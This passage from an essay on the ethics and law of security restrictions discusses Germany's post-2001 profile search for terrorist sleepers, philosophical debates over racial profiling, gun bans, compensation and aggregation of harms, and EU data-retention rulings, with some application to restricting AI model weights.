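After it emerged that some of the attackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany, the country's state and federal police tried to find a few terrorists by profile. They were looking for "sleepers", terrorists living inconspicuously until the time came to act. They agreed on a profile: a man aged 18 to 40, a student or former student, Muslim, and born in or a citizen of a country with a mostly Muslim population. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), in case 1 BvR 518/02, describes the search.

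Police forces collected records from universities, local residents' registers and the national register of foreigners. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a court in Düsseldorf ordered these bodies on 2 October 2001 to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The police received about 5.2 million records, compared them with the profile by computer and found 11,004 matches, about one in 500. The state's data protection officer reported that the other records had been deleted by 10 December.

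Germany's states together sent 31,988 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other files, including lists of people who held pilot's licences or needed security clearance under the law on nuclear energy. By the time of the ruling, the search had not identified any sleepers or led to anyone being charged as one. The list may have contained no sleepers, or the later checks may have missed them. Even if it had contained ten, there would have been more than 3,000 innocent men on it for each sleeper.

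A Moroccan student at Duisburg University, born in 1978, challenged the Düsseldorf order. Two higher courts rejected his complaints, but the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour. It applied a version of the proportionality test, and the state law passed most of it easily. The court accepted that preventing attacks on life or on the state was a legitimate aim, and that profile searches could serve it even though they affect many people and yield useful intelligence on few. It also found that no milder measure would have been equally effective.

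The court held that the benefit of such a search justifies its burden only when there is a specific danger (*konkrete Gefahr*), meaning that facts make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. Evidence that someone is preparing an attack would qualify, but the general threat of terrorism since September 2001 did not. The law was valid because it required a "present danger". The lower courts, however, had wrongly treated the mere possibility of attacks as a present danger because the possible damage was so great. In terms of the break-even formula, the judges refused to let an enormous H make up for a probability unsupported by specific facts.

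The judges considered the intrusion grave for several reasons. Officials had combined data on religion, nationality and studies, which together reveal far more than each does alone. The men on the list ran a higher risk of further investigation, and a publicly known search for Muslim foreigners could stigmatise them. The court also held that an intrusion is generally graver when it reaches many people who have done nothing to prompt it. If innocent conduct doesn't protect people from investigation, they may become wary of using the freedoms that a free society depends on them using. The search for sleepers made this worse because sleepers supposedly behave like everyone else, so conformity became a reason for suspicion.

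Two of the eight judges dissented from the finding against the lower courts. One of them, Evelyn Haas, argued that each person suffers only the intrusion into his own affairs, and that this intrusion is no worse when his neighbours suffer it too. In her view, the size of the search even protected people, since nobody stands out among millions of records. She also thought that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it needed to be to justify a search, and that a search that had to wait for a present danger would be useless.

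Haas is right that burdening a second person does not add to the first person's burden. But the majority worried about how people behave when anyone may come under investigation, and she denied that a data comparison lasting seconds would change anyone's behaviour. Whether it would is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between the millions whose records the police deleted and the thousands whose names stayed on a list.

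Requiring a specific danger also makes a search more likely to work. Suppose the police learn that one of 200 people who rented a certain kind of van is planning an attack. If they applied the test from the earlier example to those 200 people, it would probably flag the attacker and about two innocent people. The search works mostly because the evidence about the van raised the base rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200.

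The German case also shows that targeting is often less narrow than it sounds. To find 11,004 men who fitted a profile in one state, the police had to obtain the records of more than 5 million.

### Heavy burdens on a few, light burdens on many

Suppose a security programme takes up a total of a million hours of innocent people's time. That is 36 seconds each if it is spread over 100 million people, an hour each if it falls on a million people whom a test has wrongly flagged, and 100 hours each if it falls on 10,000 people who fit a narrow profile. Most people would consider the last arrangement the least fair, especially if the 10,000 share a religion or skin colour and are the same people every year.

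The best-known defence of such targeting is *Racial Profiling* (2004), by the philosopher Risse and the economist Zeckhauser. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that the police can prevent more crime for the same money and disruption by stopping or searching members of those groups more. They say profiling is plainly illegitimate if either assumption is false. They treat police abuse as a separate wrong.

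Risse and Zeckhauser mainly answer the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who argued that the resentment, hurt and loss of trust that racial profiling causes among minorities outweigh its benefits. They reply that most of this harm is "expressive", meaning that it occurs mainly because of harm attached to other practices. They suggest that in a society without racism, people would mind racial profiling no more than young men mind police attention to young men, and that if the United States abolished profiling and changed nothing else, African Americans would be only slightly better off. They would therefore count only the harm that profiling adds, which they think is modest, though they concede that they cannot prove this. They conclude that profiling might be justified in searches for contraband in certain neighbourhoods, but they doubt that it would be for drug searches on a major highway.

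That concession matters because the argument rests on guesses about imaginary societies. The method could also approve practices that together do great harm. If a group suffers ten kinds of unfair treatment, removing any one of them while the other nine remain may improve people's lives only slightly, so someone who assesses each practice separately could approve all ten. The burden of being stopped is also not always slight. Risse and Zeckhauser themselves describe the case of Elmo Randolph, an African American dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. He says that he never received a ticket. Earlier stops do not seem to have made later ones less likely, and in Press's model this kind of repetition makes strong profiling inefficient.

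Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, also challenges the defence. He imagines a society where platinum blondes have an unusually high rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that health officials would not be justified in profiling them, even if it could reduce the disease. The example may not persuade everyone, since doctors do offer tests to groups with a high rate of some illness, though those tests normally benefit the person who takes them, whereas a police search is for the benefit of others.

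Risse and Zeckhauser aim partly to show that support for some profiling is consistent with far-reaching measures against racial inequality, as Lever (2005) notes in *Why Racial Profiling is Hard to Justify*. They also insist that the police apply profiling even-handedly, including to white people when the evidence points to them. Risse later defended their central arguments against two critics in a paper also titled *Racial Profiling*. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, believes that most people are right to object to profiling, but that philosophers have yet to give a fully satisfactory explanation of what makes it wrong.

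When restrictions are aimed at catastrophic attacks, checking the two assumptions can often settle the dispute earlier. A group may have two or even ten times the average share of would-be attackers, but if the average is one in 100,000, at least 9,999 in every 10,000 members are innocent. The proposed ban on women buying arsenic failed even more clearly, because women were not more likely than men to be offenders.

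### Can voters keep a general burden in check?

Supporters of general restrictions also argue that a rule on everyone is safer because the people it burdens can vote. Justice Robert Jackson made the classic version of this argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertisements on vehicles but exempted businesses that advertised their own products on their own trucks. Railway Express, which ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold advertising space on their sides, was fined for breaking the ban.

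Jackson wrote that no practical safeguard against arbitrary government is more effective than making officials impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority. If officials can burden only a few people, they escape the "political retribution" that would follow from burdening many. He observed that a ban on all vehicle advertising would have brought the city into conflict with the great newspapers, which also advertised on vehicles. Yet he voted to uphold the city's narrower rule, because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and renting out space. His principle therefore leaves open which differences between people justify different rules, and it gives the minority little protection if courts accept weak ones.

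The legal scholar William Stuntz (2002) applied similar reasoning to the police. When officers stop one suspect, that person bears the burden while the whole neighbourhood benefits, so elected officials have little reason to limit such stops. Stopping every car on a road annoys many voters and takes more work than stopping one person. Stuntz concluded that group searches are "largely self-regulating". He meant groups defined by place and time, such as everyone in a building, and expressly excluded groups defined by race, sex or occupation.

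Stuntz thought American law had this the wrong way round. In 2000 the Supreme Court prohibited Indianapolis from stopping all cars at a roadblock to look for drugs, because the police had no grounds to suspect each driver. About 5% of the stopped cars led to drug arrests and another 4% to arrests for other offences. The court had earlier allowed roadblocks against drunk driving with a success rate below 1%. Even that rate is far above the base rate for terrorism, so drivers had much more reason to think the stops achieved something than people stopped in a search for terrorists would.

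Stuntz seems to disagree with the German judges. He welcomes a search because it affects many people, and they considered that a reason to treat it as a serious intrusion. But his argument assumes that people notice the burden. A driver stopped at a roadblock knows what the police are doing and can complain. Most of the 5.2 million men in North Rhine-Westphalia probably didn't notice when a computer checked their records, and the 11,004 who matched were a religious minority, many of them presumably foreigners without a vote. A search can therefore cover a large population without putting much pressure on politicians.

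Rules that apply to everyone have a similar weakness when they mainly burden the people who use a particular thing. The arsenic register applied to every adult, but people who never bought arsenic lost nothing by it. A rule against publishing the weights of capable AI models would likewise burden the people who develop or download them far more than those who only use a chatbot through its maker's service. If 2% of the population use the restricted thing, an average burden of 5 dollars per person means 250 dollars for each user and nothing for anyone else. The other 98% get whatever protection the rule provides without sharing the burden, so they have little reason to ask whether that protection is worth 250 dollars per user.

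Stuntz acknowledges an opposing theory that a heavy burden on a small group gives its members a strong reason to organise, while people who each lose a little do not bother. He replies that this theory fails when the people burdened are very few, powerless or unable to organise. By that standard, a large company that wants to publish a model can probably defend its interests, but scattered hobbyists and researchers abroad cannot.

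Even a restriction that burdens everyone may be too heavy if everyone is frightened. Stuntz described how American courts had allowed the police more power after crime rose and less after it fell, usually with a delay. He expected the attacks of 2001 to bring a quicker change. Voters who overestimate a danger will accept restrictions that are too heavy, and the right to object does not help them if they do not want to use it.

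### When targeting becomes possible

Targeting works when offenders often show some sign that innocent people almost never show. In the country of 100 million, suppose that half of the 1,000 offenders buy an unusual combination of materials, but only one innocent person in 100,000 does. A rule that flags those purchases would catch 500 offenders and about 1,000 innocent people, so one flagged person in three would be an offender. The original test caught almost twice as many offenders, but it also flagged so many innocent people that the police could do little with the result. However, the purchase rule misses 500 offenders, some of whom may learn to buy the materials separately.

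Behaviour can provide such a sign even when the authorities know nothing else about a person. The German court contrasted sleepers with offenders who behave unusually, whom the police can in principle look for. Evidence from American street searches also suggests that careful targeting can reduce the total burden. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers frisked even the people least likely to carry a weapon more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only the people most likely to carry one, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, including far fewer members of minorities. But the same method would work much less well against terrorism, because terrorists are much rarer in a general population than weapons are among people stopped by the police.

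Past conduct, such as the drunken violence in Mill's example, is a fairer ground for restricting someone than a profile, because the person had some control over what they did. But restrictions based on past conduct only help against people who have offended before and been caught. If most of those who would attempt a catastrophic attack have no record, a ban on people with convictions will leave most of the danger in place.

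When the authorities cannot tell who is dangerous, they can give access only to people with a credential, such as a licence or proof of a laboratory job. Identity checks for access to AI models are one version. Unlike profiling, which burdens innocent people who look dangerous, this approach burdens innocent people who cannot prove they are safe, such as amateurs, newcomers and people whose country has no body to issue the document. It works best when legitimate users are few and already belong to institutions that know them. Even then, a degree in microbiology is evidence of skill rather than good intentions, and the rare skilled person who means harm is more dangerous than most of the people the rule keeps out.

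## Do innocent people have a moral complaint?

Opponents of a general restriction often say that it punishes the innocent for the crimes of the guilty, but a restriction such as having to queue at an airport is not a punishment. The charge would be very serious if it were literally true, because almost everyone agrees that a state may not knowingly punish people who have done nothing wrong. The complaint therefore needs restating before anyone can decide how much it should count.

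### Punishment and regulation

A fine and a tax can take the same 100 dollars from a person, but with a fine the state also condemns him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that this condemnation separates punishment from the other unpleasant things a state does to people. Bennett (2018) notes in *How Should We Argue for A Censure Theory of Punishment?* that the legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch was among the first to defend a theory of punishment based on censure. On such a theory, punishing an innocent person is wrong partly because it blames him for something he did not do.

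A general restriction does not normally punish innocent people, because it burdens them without blaming them. Nobody accused the Victorians who signed the arsenic register of planning a murder, and a health officer who keeps a traveller in quarantine does not blame him for being ill.

Part of the complaint remains, though. A burglar could have avoided prison by not burgling, which is one reason he cannot object to being there. An innocent buyer cannot avoid the rule by behaving well. Since the buyer has done nothing to deserve the burden, the state has to justify it by what the rule achieves and how fairly people share the burden.

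Some regulations also convey suspicion. The German police blamed nobody when they searched for terrorist sleepers, but they still cast suspicion on Muslim students. Searching every passenger at an airport casts much less suspicion on each one.

States also enforce most regulations by punishing people who ignore them. Under the Act of 1851, a magistrate could fine a grocer for selling uncoloured arsenic to an honest farmer he had known all his life, even if the farmer used all of it on rats and nobody was harmed. If the fine condemns the grocer, the state has to explain what he did wrong.

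### Harms that depend on someone else's choice

Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Lawmakers usually apply it by weighing how bad and how likely the harm is against the value of the activity and the loss of liberty. Von Hirsch argued in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) that this weighing is incomplete when the harm is "remote", especially when it depends on another person later deciding to commit a crime. He argued that the state must then also show that it is fair to hold the first person answerable for the second person's choice, which he called the question of fair imputation.

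According to the "broken windows" theory of policing, minor disorder such as begging signals to criminals that nobody is watching an area. A beggar who sits quietly on a pavement may, without meaning to, encourage a robbery by somebody he has never met. If the theory is right, banning begging would prevent some robberies. In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Baker objects to using this as a reason to make begging a crime. He draws on the law of accomplices, under which a person's liability depends on what he did to help or encourage somebody else's offence.

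Von Hirsch and A. P. Simester developed the idea in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They argue that a person should answer for another's free choice only if he is involved in it, for example by encouraging it, helping with it, or having a duty to guard against it. A druggist is involved in a poisoning if he sold the arsenic to a man who had just threatened his wife, but not if he sold it to a plausible stranger who said he had a rat problem.

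Duff and Marshall (2014), in *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, explain why people disagree about such cases by distinguishing two principles. Under the "Harmful Conduct Principle", conduct is a candidate for criminalisation if it wrongfully causes or risks harm. Under the "Harm Prevention Principle", it is a candidate if criminalising it would efficiently prevent harm. A ban on quiet begging, like many general restrictions, could satisfy only the prevention principle. People who feel that a rule treats them as criminals may be implicitly relying on the conduct principle.

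The grocer's complaint can be partly answered. Once a reasonable register exists, a seller who ignores it weakens a scheme that protects other people, and he can fairly be blamed for that. But this holds only if the register was reasonable in the first place, because the state cannot make an act wrong just by passing a bad law and then punish people for it.

Another legal philosopher, Douglas Husak, set out conditions in *Overcriminalization* (2008) for punishing conduct that only creates a risk. The risk must be substantial, and the ban must actually reduce it. The harm risked must be one the state could forbid people from causing directly and on purpose. The person must also be to some degree at fault for risking that harm. The last condition is the hardest for a general restriction to meet, since careful and well-meaning people break such rules too.

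A developer who publishes the weights of an AI model is like the druggist. If he advertises the model as a tool for breaking into hospitals, he is involved in the break-ins. The case for blaming him is much weaker if he publishes a general-purpose model after testing it carefully, though he would be at fault if he knew of a grave danger and ignored it. Publication makes the model available to every possible attacker, while a druggist's sale reaches only one buyer, so publication can meet Husak's condition of substantial risk when an ordinary sale would not. These arguments limit what the state may condemn as a crime, but they are less of an obstacle to a tax, a licence fee or a safety standard.

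### The dispute over private guns

Philosophers have argued at length about what innocent people may demand when the state restricts guns. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Huemer (2003) counted about 77 million gun owners in the United States, roughly 2,000 for every firearm death in a year, so most owners harm nobody. The usual argument for a general restriction is that the state cannot tell in advance who will misuse a gun and so must disarm everybody. Huemer replies that this shows at most that something else outweighs the innocent owner's right to a gun, not that the owner has no such right. Similarly, you would still have a claim to your car even if giving it to a stranger would increase total welfare.

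Huemer then tries to show that the right is strong. He imagines a killer breaking into a house. The intended victim reaches for a gun beside the bed, but another person, the "accomplice", grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. The accomplice has injured nobody, yet what he did seems close to murder. Huemer thinks a government that bans guns does much the same to everyone who would have used one to survive an attack.

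Huemer's last step concerns how much good could justify such an act. Most people believe that a judge may not sentence an innocent man to death to prevent a riot that would kill several others. If causing deaths by disarming people is comparable to murder, then a ban must prevent many times as many deaths as it causes. Huemer would therefore reject a ban that saved 1,000 people a year but led to the deaths of 400 others, even though it would save 600 lives on net. He thinks similar reasoning applies to lesser rights, such as the right to choose one's recreation, so the benefit must always be much greater than the harm to the person restricted. His view would allow only a fraction of the break-even burden given by the formula.

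McMahan (2015), in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, replies that the accomplice story is a poor analogy, because a ban also disarms the attacker and the state offers protection in return. His test case is prisons, which hold an unusually high share of violent people and where guards cannot be everywhere, but hardly anyone thinks inmates would be safer with guns. McMahan argues that the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, so the state does not violate prisoners' rights by disarming them if each is safer as a result. He adds that the murder rate in American local jails was about 3 per 100,000 between 2000 and 2010, compared with 4.7 nationally in 2011.

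The prison comparison supports McMahan's moral point better than his practical one. Guards can search cells and control what comes through the gate, but no government can do that for a whole country. McMahan himself observes that when cities have banned handguns, cooperative people have given theirs up while determined criminals have kept them. A national ban might well have the same result for years.

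The philosopher Hugh LaFollette starts from the risks of allowing guns. He denies that owning a gun is a fundamental interest, since a gun is only a means to other things, and argues that guns differ from cars because their makers design them to inflict or threaten harm. Few people object to laws against drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. LaFollette also points out that one person buying a gun creates only a small risk, while letting millions of people buy guns makes some deaths certain, even though nobody can name the victims in advance. He therefore thinks the question is mainly whether the evidence shows that guns do more harm than good.

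That evidence is disputed. LaFollette cites a correlation of 0.84 across countries between handgun ownership and murder, but he accepts that cultural differences explain part of it. On the other side, Huemer cites a 1993 survey in which about 1% of some 5,000 respondents reported using a gun in self-defence, which implied 2.5 million defensive uses a year in the United States. The base-rate problem applies here too, because the estimate would have been the same if nobody in the sample had used a gun in self-defence and 1% had misremembered or exaggerated. In 2003 Huemer thought guns probably did more good than harm. In his later *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he calls the evidence inconclusive and argues that this makes a ban unjustified, because the burden of proof lies with those who want to override a right.

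The three philosophers disagree about a moral premise, so better statistics would not settle the matter. Huemer holds that a law that predictably stops some people from saving their own lives wrongs them about as seriously as killing them would. McMahan rejects this if the same law makes each of them safer on balance. LaFollette rejects it because he regards a gun as one dangerous means of protection among others, which the state may regulate like other serious risks. If Huemer's premise is right, a ban would be wrong even if it saved more than twice as many lives as were lost because of it, whereas without that premise it needs only to do enough good to justify its drawbacks.

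### Does it matter that nobody knows who will be harmed?

McMahan's reply depends on the claim that a ban makes each person safer, and Huemer has a good counterexample. A woman goes to a gun shop because her estranged husband, who is 70 pounds heavier than she is, has beaten her before. The shop turns her away because of a new law. Her husband never needed a gun to hurt her, so disarming him does not help her much. The law does not make her safer, even though it may make the average citizen safer.

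The government might answer that it does not know who such people are and that, as far as it can tell, the law improves every citizen's chances. Huemer calls this the "Ignorance Defense" and tests it on a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent person. The sheriff fabricates evidence against the owner of a car with a certain number plate, without knowing who the owner is. Any given resident is less likely to be framed than to be hurt in the riot. Yet it would be strange to say that framing someone is wrong if the sheriff knows the victim's name but acceptable if he knows only the number plate.

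Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, agree with Huemer about the woman but think that ignorance can matter. They borrow an example from Caspar Hare. A runaway trolley is about to hit five people on the track. A sixth person is on a footbridge above, and pushing him off would stop the trolley but kill him. All six are locked in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Each person has a five in six chance of living if you push, and a one in six chance if you do nothing. Someone who cared about each of the six, and knew no more than this, would push. Crummett and Swenson conclude that an action generally does not violate anyone's right to security if it gives everyone the best chance of staying safe, even though it will kill someone.

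They acknowledge that guns differ from the suitcases. A gun ban makes you safer by taking other people's guns, not yours, and you would be safest if you alone kept your gun. To deal with this, they imagine two people under attack, Abby and Bob, who are each about to receive the wrong weapon and have a 25% chance of surviving. Swapping the weapons raises both chances to 75%. Giving both weapons to Abby would raise her chance to 90% but cut Bob's to 5%. Abby cannot reasonably object to the swap by saying she would prefer to have both weapons, because that would be unfair to Bob. By the same reasoning, a gun owner cannot object to a ban by saying he would like to be its only exception.

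This is a good answer to most gun owners but not to the woman in the shop, who can tell the government who she is. Crummett and Swenson accept that a defensible law would exempt people who can show a special need. They think the state may treat those who have the need but cannot prove it like the people in the suitcases. Their argument therefore supports a general restriction only if the state makes a real effort to find out whom the restriction will hurt most.

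Restricting AI models would rarely put a user in the woman's position. Most people who download a model would lose convenience, privacy, research opportunities or money rather than the means to stay alive. The closest parallel to her is someone who uses a model to defend a hospital's computers against intruders.

### Compensation for people who give something up

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that the state may sometimes forbid a risky activity but must pay compensation when it does. Chapter 4 of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) deals with activities that might violate someone's rights but probably will not. If the law banned all of them, almost nothing would remain legal. If it allowed all of them and only required compensation for victims afterwards, people would live in fear, and some who caused harm would be unable to pay.

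Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who might have a seizure while driving. Other people may forbid him to drive, although he might well have driven all his life without an accident. Because they do this for their own safety, and because driving is an ordinary activity that matters a great deal in most people's lives, Nozick's principle of compensation requires them to make up for the disadvantage they cause him. The principle does not cover activities with no such place in ordinary life, so people who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on strangers owe him nothing.

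The person is owed compensation for the disadvantage, which may be less than everything he has lost. If the driver with epilepsy has to take taxis, he might be owed the amount by which they cost more than running a car, but nothing for the pleasure of driving. Nozick did not define disadvantage precisely. The principle is also harder to apply when a rule restricts everyone. The driver gives up something his neighbours keep, so they can compensate him, but if everyone gives up the same thing and gains the same safety, nobody is left to pay. The principle matters most for rules that formally bind everyone but mainly burden the people who use a particular thing.

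Compensation can be a substitute for what was banned instead of money. A state that banned arsenic for killing rats could have given farmers a safer poison or paid for rat-catchers. The woman in the gun shop needs a safe place to live and a quick response from the police much more than she needs a cheque. People denied the weights of an AI model might receive subsidised or vetted access to a similar one. A substitute often works better than cash because it goes only to people who have a use for it, whereas anyone could claim cash by saying they had planned to take up the banned activity. But some losses have no good substitute. A person who wanted to run a model privately on his own computer does not get that privacy from a cheap account with a company that can read his messages.

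LaFollette proposes making handgun owners liable for any harm done with their guns, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to insure against it. Owners would then bear the cost of the risk and could decide whether a gun was still worth having. This avoids a ban, but it works only for harms that an insurer can pay for, and no software publisher could buy enough insurance to cover a pandemic.

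### Can small burdens outweigh a few deaths?

A state that offers compensation still has to decide whether a rule is worth imposing. The break-even formula adds up everyone's losses and gains, which many philosophers think is sometimes wrong.

T. M. Scanlon gave the standard example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with a vast audience. The match has an hour left, and his injuries will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals can have reasons to reject a rule. No viewer's reason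 is nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers' complaints cannot be added together to outweigh his.

Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), argued that most of us already accept the kind of trade Scanlon rejects. A lower speed limit would save lives and a higher one mainly offers convenience, but few people think a government does wrong by not lowering the limit as far as it could. If the government does no wrong, enough small conveniences can outweigh some deaths.

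The United States has tested part of Norcross's factual premise. It introduced a national limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974, mainly to save fuel, and a National Research Council committee estimated ten years later that the limit had saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives in 1983. In 1987 most states raised the limit to 65 on stretches of rural motorway. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that studies of the increase had looked only at the roads where it applied, although it also let the highway patrol move officers to other roads and other safety work. The increase's effect on deaths is therefore less certain than it seems. But Norcross needs only one case in which people knowingly accept more deaths for convenience, and there are many such cases in traffic.

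Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to keep what is plausible in both positions. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", allows both choices. It compares each person's claim with the strongest claim on the other side, discards those that are too weak by comparison, and adds up the rest. Under this principle, the loss of a vital medical treatment would count against a death, but a few minutes in a queue would never count.

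Nobody can say exactly where a claim becomes strong enough to count, and the principle can also rank options in a circle. A hundred bedridden people may outweigh one death, and a million broken wrists may outweigh a hundred bedridden people, but broken wrists are too minor to count against a death at all. Each option then loses to one of the others. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the resulting problems.

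Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, rather than their final outcomes, which the cases so far mostly compare. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. If we compare final outcomes one person at a time, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first vaccine. But a parent thinking only of her own child would probably choose the second. Frick thinks we may choose it for all of them, because it offers every child the better prospect. He can therefore accept the motorway without adding up convenience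 across people, as long as each person gains more from fast travel than they lose in safety.

Frick's approach needs a limit, because it seems to let the state pick a few people at random each year for deadly medical experiments, which might improve everyone's prospects. Frick replies that the state must be able to justify each stage of a policy to everyone it affects, and it could not justify the experiment to the person it had just picked. The sheriff's plan fails the same test, because it ends with police arresting a particular innocent man. Turning away the woman in the gun shop also seems to fail it once the authorities know her situation.

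Other philosophers think the approach has deeper problems. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that judging by prospects has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the approach cannot explain why society should compensate people hurt by a risky practice it has allowed. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer would discount a complaint only for objective risk, not for mere ignorance. The woman's husband is already violent whether or not the government knows it, so on Steuwer's view her complaint should presumably keep its full strength.

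### When the theories agree

The theories differ most when a few strangers bear the risk. In each of the first three cases below, a product will kill one person this year out of 100 who live near the factory and never use it, and nobody knows which one. A ban would prevent the death. In the fourth case, the product puts all 10 million people in the country at equal risk, and a ban would prevent 50 deaths. For Norcross's approach, a life is again worth 10 million dollars. Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's principles are applied to what actually ends up happening to people.

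| What the ban costs | Norcross: add everything | Scanlon: strongest individual complaint | Voorhoeve: add relevant claims | Frick: compare prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users lose 5 dollars each | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 100 patients become permanently bedridden for lack of the product | Allow | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| One patient becomes permanently bedridden | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow |
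| Everyone is at risk, and everyone loses 5 dollars | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

No two columns are the same. In the first case, Norcross compares a total cost of 50 million dollars with a life worth 10 million, while the others compare 5 dollars with a death or a 1% chance of one. In the second, only Scanlon's principle still favours the ban, because it gives no weight to the number of patients. In the third, Frick's approach differs from the others because being certain to be bedridden is worse than a 1% chance of death.

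The disagreement disappears in the fourth case. The ban costs each person 5 dollars and removes a one in 200,000 risk of death, a benefit worth 50 dollars to each. Because everyone has the same prospects, Frick's comparison for one person is just Norcross's sum for the whole country divided by its 10 million people, so both support the ban. Scanlon and Voorhoeve also support it, because no one's loss of 5 dollars compares with a death.

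They would not agree if the ban prevented only one death in the whole country, because each person would pay 5 dollars for safety worth 1 dollar to them. Norcross and Frick would allow the product, but the other two principles would require a ban if applied to outcomes. Applied that way, those principles would also require banning most roads, which is a good reason to apply them to prospects when everybody shares a risk.

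*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a related problem from public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person in it, which creates a conflict between saving the greatest number and helping those most at risk. John finds that judging a measure by each person's prospects fits most people's intuitions in many of these cases, but perhaps not all.

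Agreement requires people to share the burden as well as the risk. Suppose the ban in the fourth case costs the country the same total of 50 million dollars, but all of it falls on the 2% of people who use the product. Each user loses 250 dollars and gains 50 dollars' worth of safety, so he is 200 dollars worse off. Everyone else gains 50 dollars. Norcross would still support the ban, but on Frick's view the users now have the strongest complaint and the ban is wrong. A tax of 5 dollars a head would raise enough to repay the users in full, and would leave everyone, including the users, 45 dollars better off than without the ban.

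## How do courts judge measures that fall on everyone?

Judges decide whether an existing law can stand when somebody objects to it, so they rarely have to choose between Norcross and Scanlon. European courts mostly use the four-question proportionality test, which they have applied several times to laws that affect almost the whole population. American courts work differently, but they have dealt most directly with the publication of dangerous code.

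### Keeping everyone's communications records

In 2006 a European Union directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of every customer's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Police wanted them because an investigator who identifies a suspect in June may need to know whom the suspect phoned in January. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws that put the directive into effect, and the cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

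The CJEU struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), although it accepted that fighting serious crime and terrorism was a legitimate aim and that the records helped. The challengers had argued that criminals could switch to anonymous ways of communicating. The court replied that this made the measure less effective but not unsuitable, so a law can pass the second step even if some criminals evade it.

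The directive failed because it went further than strictly necessary. Communications records reveal where people live, where they go and whom they know, and the judges thought that keeping these records could make people feel constantly watched. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights later summarised the ruling as finding that the directive interfered with the rights of practically the entire European population, including people whose conduct had no apparent link to serious crime. The directive was not limited to any period, place or group. It also set no proper conditions for police access, such as prior approval by a court.

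The CJEU had listed these faults together, so it was unclear whether stricter rules on access could save general retention. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that states may not keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime, however strict the rules on access. They may keep data on particular groups or places if objective evidence connects those groups or places with serious crime. But old records are useful largely because they cover people nobody suspected at the time. Limiting retention to certain districts also puts the whole burden on the people who live there.

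The court relaxed its position in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It allowed governments facing a serious threat to national security to order general retention of traffic and location data for a limited, renewable period. The threat had to be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body had to be able to review the order. The judges reasoned that such threats are more serious than ordinary crime and can justify more serious intrusions. Like the German judges in the search for sleepers, they required evidence of an actual threat, but that evidence could concern the country as a whole rather than a specific plot.

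The 2020 ruling also allowed general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to combat serious crime. For some online offences, such as sharing images of child abuse, the address may be the only clue to who did it.

Four years later the court extended this to crime in general. Case C-470/21 concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted works illegally online. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024), the main condition is that the stored data must not allow precise conclusions about anyone's private life. To meet it, states must require companies to keep IP addresses in "genuinely watertight separation" from other kinds of data, as the Greek copyright body OPI explains in its summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*. The court also feared that without stored IP addresses, offences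 committed entirely online would routinely go unpunished.

Fighting copyright infringement is a much less serious aim than stopping terrorism, yet the court allowed a measure that covers everybody because it considered the intrusion on each person slight. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling a major reversal that permits mass, automated access to people's identities, often without prior review by a court. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, in the legal journal eucrim, says more mildly that the court partly departed from its strict line. The rulings can be reconciled if the separation of stored data works, because an address that nobody can connect with anything else reveals little. But customers cannot check how their provider stores its data, so they have to rely on regulators to do it.

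### Decrypting six people's messages

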